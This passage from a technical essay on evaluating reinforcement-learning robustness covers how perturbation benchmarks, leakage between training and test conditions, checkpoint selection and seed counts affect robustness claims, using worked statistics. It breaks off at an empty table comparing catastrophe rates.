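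A robustness claim is still too broad if it names only the component that changed, such as the starting state. In RL-ViGen's driving tasks, a method called SVEA had a return of about 90 in training, 98 under mildly different weather and 3.3 on new road layouts. Wibowo and colleagues class both changes as shifts in the starting state.

Percentage losses can mislead too. On the same driving tasks, the DrQ method had the smallest worst-case loss, at 58%, which Wibowo and colleagues take as a sign of consistency. But DrQ scored only about 38 in training, while another method, SRM, still scored 45 after losing about half its return in the hardest weather. The training scores are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published curves.

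Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark by Gu and colleagues, adds random noise to different parts of the interaction between a policy and its environment. PPO scored 5,751 on a simulated two-legged runner without noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the score to 901 when added to the observations and to 3,790 when added to the actions. This doesn't prove that the policy is more sensitive to sensor noise in general, since 0.1 may be a large error for a sensor reading and a small one for a motor command.

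Reward noise has to be tested differently because a frozen policy doesn't receive the reward as an input. Changing the reward at test time changes the score but not the behavior. Gu and colleagues therefore added the noise during training and tested without it. The policies scored 6,812 and 6,351, both above the baseline. This is evidence about how PPO learns from imperfect feedback and should not count as a deployment test.

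### Seventeen robust methods on one set of tests

Robustness methods are hard to compare when each paper uses its own tests. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts 17 robust and 6 standard methods into one library and evaluates them on a total of 273 perturbation settings. The main comparison covers 14 robust and 6 standard methods on 220 settings in simulated locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving. Half of these settings are for online methods, which learn by interacting with the simulator, and half are for offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. Each method was trained with five seeds, and each frozen policy was run for 20 episodes per setting.

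The settings have four levels of severity. For the walking and hopping robots, the mildest level multiplies gravity, body shape or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the strongest by 0.6 or 1.4. On these robots, a score of 0 means random actions and 100 means an expert policy. From the mildest level to the strongest, the scores of both the robust and standard methods fell, and the robust methods' average lead over all tasks shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1.

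Part of that lead comes from the algorithms these methods build on. Chen and colleagues tested three offline methods that learn to generate possible futures and train on them. These beat the average standard method by 9.8 points. But all three build on a strong offline algorithm called IQL, which they beat by only 2.5 points, with a 95% bootstrap interval from −0.3 to 4.9. The two groups of online methods gained more over their base algorithms, 5.5 and 6.6 points. But two of the online methods trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm, PPO, trained for 2 million, so longer training may account for some of the difference.

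The training ranges also matter. Domain randomization with SAC, another standard algorithm, used training multipliers between 0.9 and 1.1 for the walking and hopping robots, so the mildest test settings were exactly at the edge of that range.

Most robust methods have a declared target, the kind of shift they are supposed to withstand. Chen and colleagues ran more detailed tests on the hopping robot to see whether these targets predict performance, and concluded that they do so only partly. Domain randomization with SAC, which targets changes in dynamics, came first among online methods under those changes and also under delays. ATLA-SA, which trains PPO against an adversary that distorts its observations, came first for observations and also for disturbed actions. Both methods led on their declared targets, but the targets did not predict their second strengths. Among offline methods, the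 leader varied from one kind of shift to another. ATLA-SA's result also shows that robustness can carry over from one component to another, at least on this robot, though this could only be learned by testing the second component.

Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online method and the strongest offline method under several shifts at once. In one task, a hopping robot had altered friction, mass and motor strength, noisy motors, delayed actions and occasional pushes. In the other, an arm pushing an object faced a similar mixture and a displaced goal. The combined shifts lowered scores more than any single shift did and left both methods with less than half their nominal scores. Among the single shifts, changes in dynamics did the most damage in both tasks. Delay came second for the hopping robot and lowered the score by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes the robot fall.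 For the arm, the displaced goal came second and lowered the score by about a quarter.

### The same success rate with different costs

Chen and colleagues also measured safety separately from performance, in a task where a simulated robot arm opens a drawer. An episode succeeds if the drawer opens more than 30 centimetres. The safety measure is a cost related to the arm's joint limits, with a budget of 20 per episode. Each of the fourteen shifted conditions moves one factor, such as friction or action delay, outside the reference range and lets the others vary as in training.

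Domain-randomized PPO and SPiDR both had a success rate of 99.6%, but 84% of episodes stayed within the cost budget with SPiDR, compared with 0% with domain-randomized PPO. SPiDR trains under a cost constraint and adds a penalty where differently randomized simulators make different predictions about what will happen next. The results come from three training seeds and 128 episodes per condition.

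The two policies would have looked equal in a paper that reported only success. It is less clear why they differ, because the listed settings for domain-randomized PPO contain no cost budget. Nothing in its objective discouraged the costly movements, so it might have exceeded the budget even without a shift. A learner with the same cost constraint but no robustness mechanism would help separate the effects of the two, but the experiment didn't include one. SPiDR also exceeded the budget in 16% of episodes, which a constrained MDP can allow but which would matter to the arm's owner.

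When actions reached a simulated humanoid late, the two policies with the highest performance scores kept it upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes.

### Faults in the middle of an episode

Most of the changes described so far were in place before the episode began. A real robot can also lose a camera image or have its target moved while it is working. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests such changes on 17 robot policies. Most are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. These models usually learn mainly from recorded demonstrations rather than by RL, but the same reasoning applies to testing both. The benchmark has 22 static shifts, set before the episode, and 20 runtime shifts, which begin during it.

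Without shifts, the policies succeeded in 64% to 98% of episodes on eight household-style manipulation tasks. The averages fell to between 34% and 71% under static shifts and between 35% and 82% under runtime shifts. Runtime shifts lowered success by an average of 26.5 percentage points. They also changed the ranking of the policies. FastWAM beat π0.5 by 98% to 93% in normal conditions but lost by 70% to 74% under runtime shifts.

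Static and runtime versions of a similar change also gave different results. A policy called LingBot-VA succeeded in 57% of episodes when the object's container started in a new position, and in 29% when the container moved during the episode. It did better with runtime camera changes (61%) than with static ones (6%), possibly because it had already done part of the task when the camera shifted late.

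Most of the policies succeeded in about 90% of episodes or more when the instruction was reworded without changing its meaning, but rewording would not lower the score of a policy that ignores language. In the observations that motivated *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, high-scoring models made nearly the same movements when meaningless tokens replaced the instruction.

How a system responds to a fault can matter as much as the policy's ability to continue. In another experiment with five policies, pausing after a runtime shift raised the average success rate of four by 19 to 28 points but lowered the fifth's by 16, so pausing is not a safe default for every policy.

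Combinations again produced the lowest scores. Five policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of episodes under one static shift and in 87% to 99% under another, but in only 9% to 13% under both together. If the two shifts caused failures independently, the rates would have been 63% or higher. The gap could be strong evidence that robustness to single shifts doesn't carry over to combinations, but the combination may also have made most of the tasks impossible. The five scores are nearly identical, and with eight test tasks, a policy that always solved one task and never the other seven would score 12.5%. Human reviewers checked 1,648 shifted versions of tasks over six rounds, but each version contained only one shift. Training policies under the combination, as Witty and colleagues trained agents on each edited Amidar board, would show what score is attainable.

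### Who chooses the perturbations?

The simulated perturbations in all of these benchmarks form a distribution that somebody picked by hand, so a good average over them is only a good result on one more known distribution. Packer and colleagues say they chose their ranges so that a policy trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one, so a large drop for such policies is partly a result of the design.

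The choice of weights can decide which method scores higher. In the robot-hand results above, PIE-G averages 44% and SGQN 38% when the three changes are weighted equally. If camera changes get half the weight and the other two a quarter each, SGQN leads by 41.5% to 37% on the same results.

There is also no neutral scale for the size of a perturbation. Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur changed the images by only 13% but cut the policy's performance to a third of its nominal level. A change in brightness altered the same images seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

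Defenders of these tests can reply that naming the changed component and plotting a severity curve at least makes the claim checkable. It is unclear which experiment could refute "robust to distribution shift", whereas a curve of success against action delay can be tested directly. An engineer can also measure the delay on a real robot and find the corresponding point on the curve. Chen and colleagues did this for the battery task, where the real platform's delay of 83 milliseconds and motor command error of 0.020 radians both fell on the second of the four severity steps. Readers who dislike the benchmark's weights can also apply their own if the paper reports each setting separately.

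This reply works for factors that someone has named and measured. It is weaker for surprises, and the tests lose some of their value when developers train on the listed perturbations. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* provides 39,390 training trajectories with shifted conditions. It also reports fine-tuning π0.5 on a small set of examples from five kinds of shift and testing it on other tasks. Success rose from 20% to 96% with an obstacle in the robot's path, and from 8% to 21% with a changed camera. The obstacle result is a real improvement, but the policy has now trained on obstacles in the path, so its score on them is no longer evidence about unfamiliar faults.

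Single-factor curves also leave out nearly all combinations of changes. The drawer task varies seven factors, each of which can stay in its reference range or take one of two values outside it. This gives 2,186 combinations with at least one factor outside its range, and the test covers 14 of them.

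## When is a reported shift not a shift for the policy tested?

A test condition can differ from the nominal environment but still have appeared in the policy's training. A score can also drop under a shift because the new conditions are harder for any policy. The reported numbers are correct in both cases, but readers can easily mistake them for a measure of how the policy handles conditions it wasn't trained on.

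### Test conditions inside the training range

Domain randomization makes it easy to mistake an ordinary held-out test for a distribution shift. Suppose a study tests two walking robots at a friction of 0.6. The first trained only at 0.8, so it faces new physics. The second trained at random values between 0.4 and 1.2, so its test is an ordinary held-out one. If the second robot does better, the result is useful to someone who expects a friction of 0.6. But it shows the benefit of training on the right range, and is little evidence about ranges that nobody anticipated.

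As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, some conditions in their humanoid tests were new to plain PPO but not to the policies it was compared with. Plain PPO trained on the nominal robot, while domain-randomized PPO and SPiDR trained with varied physics, including action delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds. The survival test used delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds, so only delays above 60 milliseconds were new to the randomized policies. Of the 29 altered conditions in the full humanoid test, six were inside the randomized training range, eighteen were on its boundary and five were beyond it.

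The remedy is to publish each method's training range next to the test settings, as Chen and colleagues do for the humanoid and the drawer task. This takes a table and no computing time. The drawback is that many test settings no longer count as evidence about new conditions. Here, only five of the 29 still do. Replacing the others requires settings further outside the training range, where the task may become impossible.

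Conversely, an unchanged test can be a shift for one of the policies. Garcin and colleagues trained some agents on generated levels that had drifted away from the target task. Those agents did badly on both the original training levels and the held-out ones, so their generalization gap was small and did not reveal the problem.

### Different seeds, same level

A new level seed can produce a level the policy has already trained on. The lava grid has only nine levels, so a hundred training seeds will almost certainly produce all nine, and a hundred new seeds would then only repeat them.

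In some tasks, changing the seed does not change the starting state. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGym 2.0*, tested policies for a simulated household humanoid on 100 seeds per task, which normally determine where the objects lie. But they disclose that the dishwasher-closing task and two cupboard tasks always begin in the same state. Their simulator is exactly reproducible, so a policy without randomness of its own would repeat the same episode 100 times in each of these tasks.

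A policy can also be selected on the same layouts that produced its training data. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) repaired a compressed robot policy by training it to imitate episodes played by the larger original. Jia then chose a checkpoint, a saved version of the network, using the twelve layouts on which those episodes were recorded, and tested it on twelve others. The chosen checkpoint succeeded in 24 of 36 attempts on the selection layouts and 18 of 36 on the held-out ones. The original policy succeeded in 19 and 17, so the held-out layouts were not much harder. Familiar layouts, the selection itself and chance could all have contributed to the chosen checkpoint's higher score on the selection layouts.

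Exact duplicate levels can be found by hashing, which turns each level's description into a short code that is always the same for identical descriptions. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, hashed the grid, the agent's position and direction, and the contents of its pocket, then removed repeats within and between the training, validation and test maps.

Hashing takes almost no computing time, but someone has to decide what counts as the same level. A mirror image has a different hash, although it may pose the same problem. Removing repeats also changes what the test estimates. A layout that the generator produces often should weigh heavily in the failure rate F(p), but after removal it counts once or not at all. In the lava grid, removing every layout seen in training would leave nothing to test.

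### Choosing a policy by its test score

Test conditions can influence a policy even if it never trains on them. Suppose a researcher trains policies with gravity randomized within 10%, 20% and 30% of normal, tests each policy at 1.4 times normal gravity, and publishes the best. The researcher has then used the test to choose the training range. The published score will also tend to be too high, because the best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

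If 20 checkpoints each have a true success rate of 50% and are tested on 100 independent episodes, the best one will score about 59% on average. *BiGym 2.0* also evaluates 20 checkpoints on 100 episodes each. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that the best checkpoint's score exceeded the average of the last five by 5.5 to 13.6 points, depending on the method. Part of the difference was real, since some policies got worse late in training. On a plate-moving task, ACT had the higher peak but Diffusion Policy had the higher late average, so the ranking of these two imitation methods depended on the selection rule.

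Studies of RL on language models have also found that selecting peak scores inflates results. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), two peak scores chosen on about 36 questions, 66.7% and 41.7%, fell to 55.6% and 35.0% in an evaluation with 500 samples. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Choosing peak checkpoints instead of stopping at a fixed training budget added 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the study's own methods. The main results held because both groups gained about equally, but several leads of less than a point reversed.

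Checkpoint selection mattered even less in a large test of ship navigation. In *JaxNaviSim*, Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026) trained policies on recorded traffic in the Singapore Strait from January to September 2024 and tested them on traffic from October to December. They first chose checkpoints using the whole test period, then repeated the comparison using October to choose checkpoints and November and December to compute the final scores. Two of the ten methods, whose intervals overlapped, swapped places in the ranking for reaching destinations, and the rest of the ranking stayed the same.

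The number of test episodes helps to explain this. For the best of k policies, all tested on the same n levels, Hoeffding's margin grows to

√( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

as long as the test levels had no influence on how the k policies trained. With δ = 0.05, choosing among 20 policies widens the margin from 13.6 to 18.3 percentage points for 100 levels, but only from 1.4 to 1.8 points for 10,000. The ship study has between 2,454 and 7,600 test episodes in each of the four regions compared.

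Hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, raise the same problem. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found that tuning results can depend strongly on the training seeds used. They recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing. Reveron-Fonseca followed this advice and used 18 extra training runs to choose a learning rate for two network designs.

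A robustness claim needs to be tested on shifts, as well as seeds, that were not used for tuning. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes holding out whole environments to test tuned hyperparameters. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) asks researchers to state which environments they use for training and which for evaluation, and to compare algorithms only on the evaluation environments. A team could, for example, tune on changes in gravity and test on changes in friction and delay. The final test would then cover fewer shifts, and the policy would probably score lower on them.

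Validation also uses data and computing time. In the ship study, setting October aside removes 31 of the 92 test days. *AIPO* (2026), which trains language models to reason, holds out part of the training data and scores every RL method on it every 10 steps, or 20 times in a 200-step run.

A rule fixed in advance, such as always taking the last checkpoint, avoids these drawbacks but can select a poor policy. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) found that common selection rules can pick a policy considerably worse than the best one in a training run. They recommend choosing the policy by its performance on validation episodes, within a limit on computing time.

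### Opening the test once

Separate test levels lose their value if researchers look at the results, change the method and test again. A sealed panel prevents this by having researchers set the test conditions aside and commit to a policy and an analysis before running the test once. Jia fixed the choice of checkpoint before any held-out evaluation, then ran the test once for each of three neighbouring checkpoints. Reveron-Fonseca sealed 64 maps in the same way.

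The panel can be used to answer only the questions that its owners thought of beforehand. Reveron-Fonseca later added networks to explain the main result, but had to test them on maps that were already open and labeled those comparisons exploratory. Making a new panel takes little effort if a generator can produce the maps, but much more if it requires another season of ship traffic or new robot trials. Small panels also give imprecise estimates. With 36 attempts, the 95% margin around a success rate of 50% is about 16 percentage points. Sealing levels from the training generator doesn't create a shift, so they still provide only a held-out test.

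### Harder conditions or failed transfer?

Suppose a policy scores 90 in the nominal environment and 70 after a shift. A retrained reference, trained directly under the shifted conditions, reaches only 72. The drop then splits into two parts:

nominal − shifted = (nominal − reference) + (reference − shifted)

90 − 70 = (90 − 72) + (72 − 70) = 18 + 2

Only 2 of the 20 points lost reflect a failure to transfer, because a policy trained for these conditions also loses the other 18.

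Kirk and colleagues point out that the size of a generalization gap may mean little when training and test rewards aren't comparable. Comparing the transferred policy with the reference also avoids this problem, because both are scored in the same environment under the same reward.

In *ASPECT* (2026), most of the drop in performance was a failure to transfer. A PPO policy had to pick up an unfamiliar object in a room with new walls and a new floor. It succeeded in 3.2 of 10 attempts on average, against 9.2 after further training in the new room until its performance levelled off. Since no score can exceed 10, the new task's difficulty accounts for at most 0.8 points of the drop, while the transfer failure accounts for 6.0. After only 20,000 steps of further training, the policy reached 7.6. Using that score as the reference would have put the transfer failure at 4.4 and made the task look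 harder than it is.

The reference can also be a revised policy or an exact solution. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses language models to write policies as readable programs. Performance fell on randomized layouts, but one revision of the code, made without new trials, restored 100% success in all three target configurations, so the layouts were not too hard. In small gridworlds, dynamic programming can compute the best attainable result exactly by working through every state and action. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses gridworlds partly for this reason. The method takes little compute there but is impractical for a robot with cameras.

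If another policy does better under the same shift, even without avoiding the whole loss, then part of the loss was avoidable. When Pham and colleagues added sea currents in one region, a policy trained by imitation reached its destination in 65% of episodes instead of 89%. With a safety layer that predicts where nearby ships will go and replaces actions that would lead to a collision, it did so in 71% of episodes, so at least 6 of the 24 percentage points lost were avoidable.

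Full retraining takes the most computing time of these remedies. Chen and colleagues test PPO on one simulated walking robot under 24 altered settings. Their five training runs take about 4 hours in total on a high-end graphics processor, so five reference runs for each setting would take about 96 hours. A study could shorten this by training reference runs only for the settings where scores fall most.

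A small transfer failure is also hard to measure. If each policy's score is its success rate over 1,000 episodes, the 2-point difference in the example has a margin of error of about 4 points, even before counting differences between training runs.

The split doesn't change the total, which is what matters for safety. If 90 and 70 are the percentages of episodes without a violation, episodes with a violation have risen from 10 to 30 in every 100. Difficulty is a fair defence of an algorithm in a comparison, but it doesn't justify switching the robot on, because a person it hits is hurt whether or not a retrained policy would have hit them too.

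The split shows which remedy could help. In the example, retraining would prevent only 2 of the 30 violations, so the operator would need a slower robot, better brakes or a rule against working in these conditions. In the ship study, the imitation policy collided in 32% of episodes when the current was present, but in only 2% when the safety layer was added. Nearly all those collisions were therefore avoidable, although the layer recovered only a quarter of the lost arrivals. A safety study has to compare the policy's violations with the reference's separately from reward, and train the reference under the same cost budget. Otherwise the reference may score higher by taking more risks.

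### Perturbations that never reach the policy

If the centre cell of the lava grid becomes slippery, the edge-walking policy gets the same results as before because it never enters that cell. In Wibowo and colleagues' account of shifts, a changed component alters the distribution of the interaction only if it affects situations that actually occur. The policy's perfect score is accurate for its usual route, and avoiding a hazard is a real form of safety, but the score is no evidence that the policy can cross a slippery cell if it starts somewhere else.

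Timing can have the same effect. In one of Chen and colleagues' combined tests, a push hits the hopping robot once every 625 steps, at a time redrawn for each episode. If the first push is equally likely at any of those steps, a robot that falls after 300 steps will avoid it in about half its episodes, so the worst policies face the fewest pushes.

Sometimes a perturbation reaches the sensors but has almost no effect on what the policy does. Pham and colleagues added random errors to the observed positions of nearby ships and counted the episodes that ended in a collision:

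| Typical position error | Imitation policy | With the safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 1.1% |
| 10 metres | 19.4% | 18.2% |
| 25 metres | 19.4% | 26.1% |
| 50 metres | 19.6% | 28.6% |

Position errors do not change the imitation policy's score, which suggests that the policy makes little use of the positions. The unchanged score is therefore little evidence of robustness, and the policy collides in a fifth of episodes even with exact positions. The safety layer uses the positions to predict where ships will go, so it loses nearly all its benefit when the errors reach 10 metres and does harm when they are larger.

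Testers can log how often a perturbation was active and whether it changed the policy's actions. Pham and colleagues recorded how often the safety layer found no action it predicted to be collision-free. This rose from 0.14 times per episode with exact positions to 7.3 times with position errors of 50 metres, so the perturbation clearly affected the layer's decisions. Such logs are easy to keep in a simulator, but on a real robot the tester may not know the true state.

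Another check is to show that the perturbation harms at least one working policy. Jia tried to repair the compressed policy by adding fixed offsets to its movement commands. No offset helped, but the same offsets clearly degraded working policies, so they were large enough to matter. This check requires a second policy and another round of test episodes.

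## How many training seeds does a comparison need?

The scores of a robust method, its baseline and a retrained reference all depend on the seeds used in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) measured this effect with TRPO, a standard algorithm for continuous control. They trained it ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed, and then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A two-sample t-test, averaged over the whole of training, gave t = 9.0916 and p = 0.0016.

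The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large between two groups that don't really differ, as was the case here. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and the experiment shows only one of them, so it proves that such a split can happen but doesn't measure how often. There was plenty of opportunity for it to happen in papers of the time, since some averaged fewer than five runs and others reported only the best few of a larger number. Henderson and colleagues did not recommend a particular number of runs, but suggested that researchers might find one using power analysis, a standard method for choosing sample sizes.

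### False positives and missed differences

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah as if they came from different algorithms, though both sets used the same unmodified DDPG code. Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031. A 95% bootstrap interval for the difference in return ran from 259 to 1,564, which excludes zero. Both results are false positives at the usual 5% significance level.

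Besides producing false positives, a test can miss real differences. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real difference. Colas and colleagues illustrated this with two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. Five runs of each gave average returns of 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. Given the spread in those runs, the test would miss a real difference of this size 51% of the time with five runs of each, and 19% of the time with ten. When they ran ten of each, the p-value fell to 0.0037.

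To measure false positives, they repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and counted how often a test found a significant difference between the groups. With five runs per group, the false positive rate was about 10% for the bootstrap test, twice its nominal rate, and slightly above 5% for Welch's test. They advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

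A bootstrap confidence interval can be too narrow when there are few training runs, because resampling cannot produce a score worse than the worst one observed. With three runs, each resample draws three scores with replacement, and the chance that all three are the lowest score is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the lowest observed score to the highest. If scores are equally likely to fall above or below the true mean, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

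Large benchmarks produce more false positives. The robustness comparison by Chen and colleagues covers 220 perturbation settings. If two methods were equally good in all of them, testing each setting separately at the 5% level would still produce about 11 false positives on average.

### From a standard deviation to a seed count

The number of runs needed depends on two quantities: the seed-to-seed standard deviation s, which measures how much the scores of one algorithm vary between training seeds, and the difference d that the comparison should be able to detect. With n runs per algorithm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). For the test to have the desired power, d must be z_a + z_b standard errors away from zero, where z_a is set by the false-positive rate and z_b by the power. Solving for n gives

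n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z_a is 1.96 and z_b is 0.84. Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* applies the formula to RL on language models, with a seed-to-seed standard deviation of about 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The numerator is 2 × 2.8² × 0.05² = 0.0392. For a gain of 5 points, dividing by 0.05² gives 16 runs per arm. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. A gain of 3 points needs 44 runs per arm, and a gain of 2 points needs 99, or 198 trained models in total (the rounded values of z give exactly 98 per arm, the unrounded ones slightly more).

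The value of s must come from the spread between independent training runs. Verma points out that neither the variation between checkpoints of a single run nor the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions measures this spread. A small pilot study can also underestimate s. In an example from Colas and colleagues, the correct standard deviation requires 17 runs per algorithm. A five-run pilot could easily underestimate it by 40%, which would reduce the calculated requirement to only 7 runs.

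Reducing s can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's experiments, models stored in a compressed 4-bit format varied about a third as much between seeds as those in the usual 16-bit format, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7. In the same book, Verma retracts an earlier claim that the compressed format does not reduce quality, because that claim rested on a single seed. Verma accepts single-seed results for quantities that barely vary within a run, such as how many words a text-generation shortcut gets right at a time, but not for a 2-point gain from training.

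### Seed noise in language-model training

Five points is at the high end of what recent studies of language models report. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), three runs of a new method averaged 87.68% over 14 benchmarks and three runs of its baseline averaged 84.54%, with standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.32 points. For this gain of 3.14 points, the formula gives less than one run per arm. Three runs give only a rough estimate of s, and its true value could plausibly be from half to six times the observed one. Even if it were six times as large, seven runs per arm would be enough.

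Other studies found a similarly small spread. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. One likely reason is that all runs in such studies start from the same pretrained model, whereas a HalfCheetah policy starts from random weights. The seed in these studies changes only the order of the data and the sampling of answers.

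The training method in *MLToolBench* (2026) beat its baseline by 20.8 points on familiar kinds of tasks and by 5.0 points out of distribution, with standard deviations over three seeds between 0.6 and 1.0 in both cases. Both leads therefore look real, but the close agreement between seeds on familiar tasks did not indicate that the lead would shrink by about three-quarters out of distribution.

Seed noise can also be larger than the effects under study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing the seed when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model affected the results more than any tested change to the data or recipe. It estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per arm, and detecting a 3.2-point effect about 40. Both estimates are consistent with a standard deviation of about 5 points across seeds. This noise arose in fine-tuning,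 a step that often precedes RL. It also depended on what was measured, since the models reasoned in Greek, as intended, equally consistently on all three seeds.

The choice of seed can even change which method appears better. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm for language models, with a variant on competition mathematics. On the seed used for the main experiment, the variant solved 8.6% of problems on the first attempt and GRPO solved 7.6%, but GRPO led on the other two seeds, by 0.1 and 0.5 points. With 256 attempts per problem, the variant led on all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points, so the extra runs support its advantage there but not on the first attempt.

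Many papers still rely on one run. Every original main result in *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) comes from a single training run with seed 0, and its additional experiments use two seeds. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) also used a single run for most configurations, with a second seed for the three most important. The paper calls its two seeds "variance indicators, not distributions". Pooling 21,342 question records from both seeds gave p = 0.00027 for the main improvement, which is strong evidence that these particular models differ, but there are only two models per method.

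### Pooling runs across a suite of tasks

Dozens of runs per task are out of reach for many benchmarks. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time under the standard protocol, according to Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Their solution is to use the runs from all tasks together. They build a stratified bootstrap interval as follows:

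1. Train N runs on each of M tasks, and rescale the scores so that tasks are comparable. On Atari, random play scores 0 and an average human player scores 1.
2. For each task separately, draw N scores with replacement from its N runs. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Pool the M × N drawn scores and compute a summary statistic, such as the mean.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (they used 50,000), and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the 95% interval.

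The sampling is stratified because every resample contains exactly N scores from each task. The tasks stay fixed, so the interval describes what new training runs on the same tasks would give.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarizing scores with the interquartile mean. With ten runs on each of 26 games, this means dropping the lowest 65 and highest 65 of the 260 scores and averaging the other 130. A few games with enormous scores can dominate an ordinary mean, while an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing the median. The median is also biased when there are few runs. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median differed by 0.05 between 3 runs and 100, while the expected interquartile mean differed by only 0.006.

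They tested the intervals by training an algorithm called DER 200 times on each of the 26 games. They drew 10,000 smaller sets of these runs, built an interval from each set, and counted how many intervals contained the value computed from all 200 runs. With ten runs per game, close to 95% of the 95% intervals did so, for both the median and the interquartile mean. With three runs per game, the intervals were too narrow. For a single game, the method needs at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games coverage was still below 95% with 30.

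With three runs per task, intervals from resampling are too narrow, and adding tasks does not fully fix this. Resampling N runs gives a variance of the mean that is (N − 1)/N times what it should be on every task. For a mean over many tasks, a nominal 95% interval would therefore cover the true mean about 89% of the time with three runs per task and 94% with ten.

Unlike Colas and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests, because a test reduces the evidence to a yes or no, and readers often take a "no" as proof that two methods are equal. An interval also shows how large a difference the data still allow. A researcher who follows this advice can still use the power formula to choose the number of runs, then publish an interval.

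### Failures too rare for ten runs

A better method of computing confidence intervals cannot correct for a failure that never appeared in the sample. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, and computed several kinds of 95% interval from ten runs. Four of the intervals were too optimistic and missed the true average, as estimated from 250 runs. About 5% of DQN's runs on this task end in very poor policies, but none of the ten did. The chance of seeing no such failure in ten runs is about 60% (0.95^10), so most researchers who used ten runs would overestimate the average and underestimate the spread.

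About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals on this task, and 30 for an accurate average. One interval based on ten runs did contain the true average, but it came from a method that assumes very little about the distribution of scores and produces extremely wide intervals. That method needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference between DQN and another algorithm, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

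Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe RL. CRAX runs both the physics and the learning on a graphics processor, which makes it fast enough to test many seeds. The full evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that it would have taken nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used benchmark of this kind. The tasks include keeping a humanoid under a low ceiling and steering a robot around hazards. Each task has a cost budget of 25 per episode.

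They trained seven safe RL methods and unconstrained PPO with 20 seeds on the easiest version of each of the eight tasks, and measured how the 95% interval around the average final score narrows with more seeds. Its half-width, averaged over methods, tasks, reward and cost, was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the intervals overlapped during most of training, and the ranking of the methods remained unclear.

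Tomilin and colleagues describe the gains beyond five seeds as small and use ten for their main results. This is reasonable for a benchmark with large differences between methods, but it isn't a general rule. If the spread between runs stays the same, an interval based on Student's t distribution shrinks by a factor of 2.6 from five seeds to twenty, which can decide a close comparison. The interval's width also depends on the task. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% of the mean on the two easiest tasks and about 30% on the three hardest. On the hardest it was still about 30% with twenty seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy.

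The interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 on two tasks: Reacher Reach, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target among hazards, and Point Push, in which a small robot pushes a block to a goal. The first three runs happened to agree, but the next 17 varied much more, which a reader could not have predicted from the three-seed interval. If one run in five fails, three runs will include no failure about half the time. The usual advice to add seeds until the interval is narrow would have ended the experiment after three seeds, when the interval was most misleading.

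More seeds would not have corrected every comparison in CRAX. Changing one setting of PPO, which limits how far the policy can move in each update, raised the rewards of three methods on Point Push from between 25 and 34 to about 81. That put them ahead of FOCOPS, which had beaten them under the original setting.

### When the summary discards the failures

The interquartile mean is robust because it ignores extreme scores, but in a safety study the extreme scores may be what matters. Suppose two algorithms each produce ten policies, and a tester measures every policy's catastrophe rate. A quarter of ten is 2.5, which rounds down to two, so for each algorithm the interquartile mean drops the two policies with the highest catastrophe rates and the two with the lowest.

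| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
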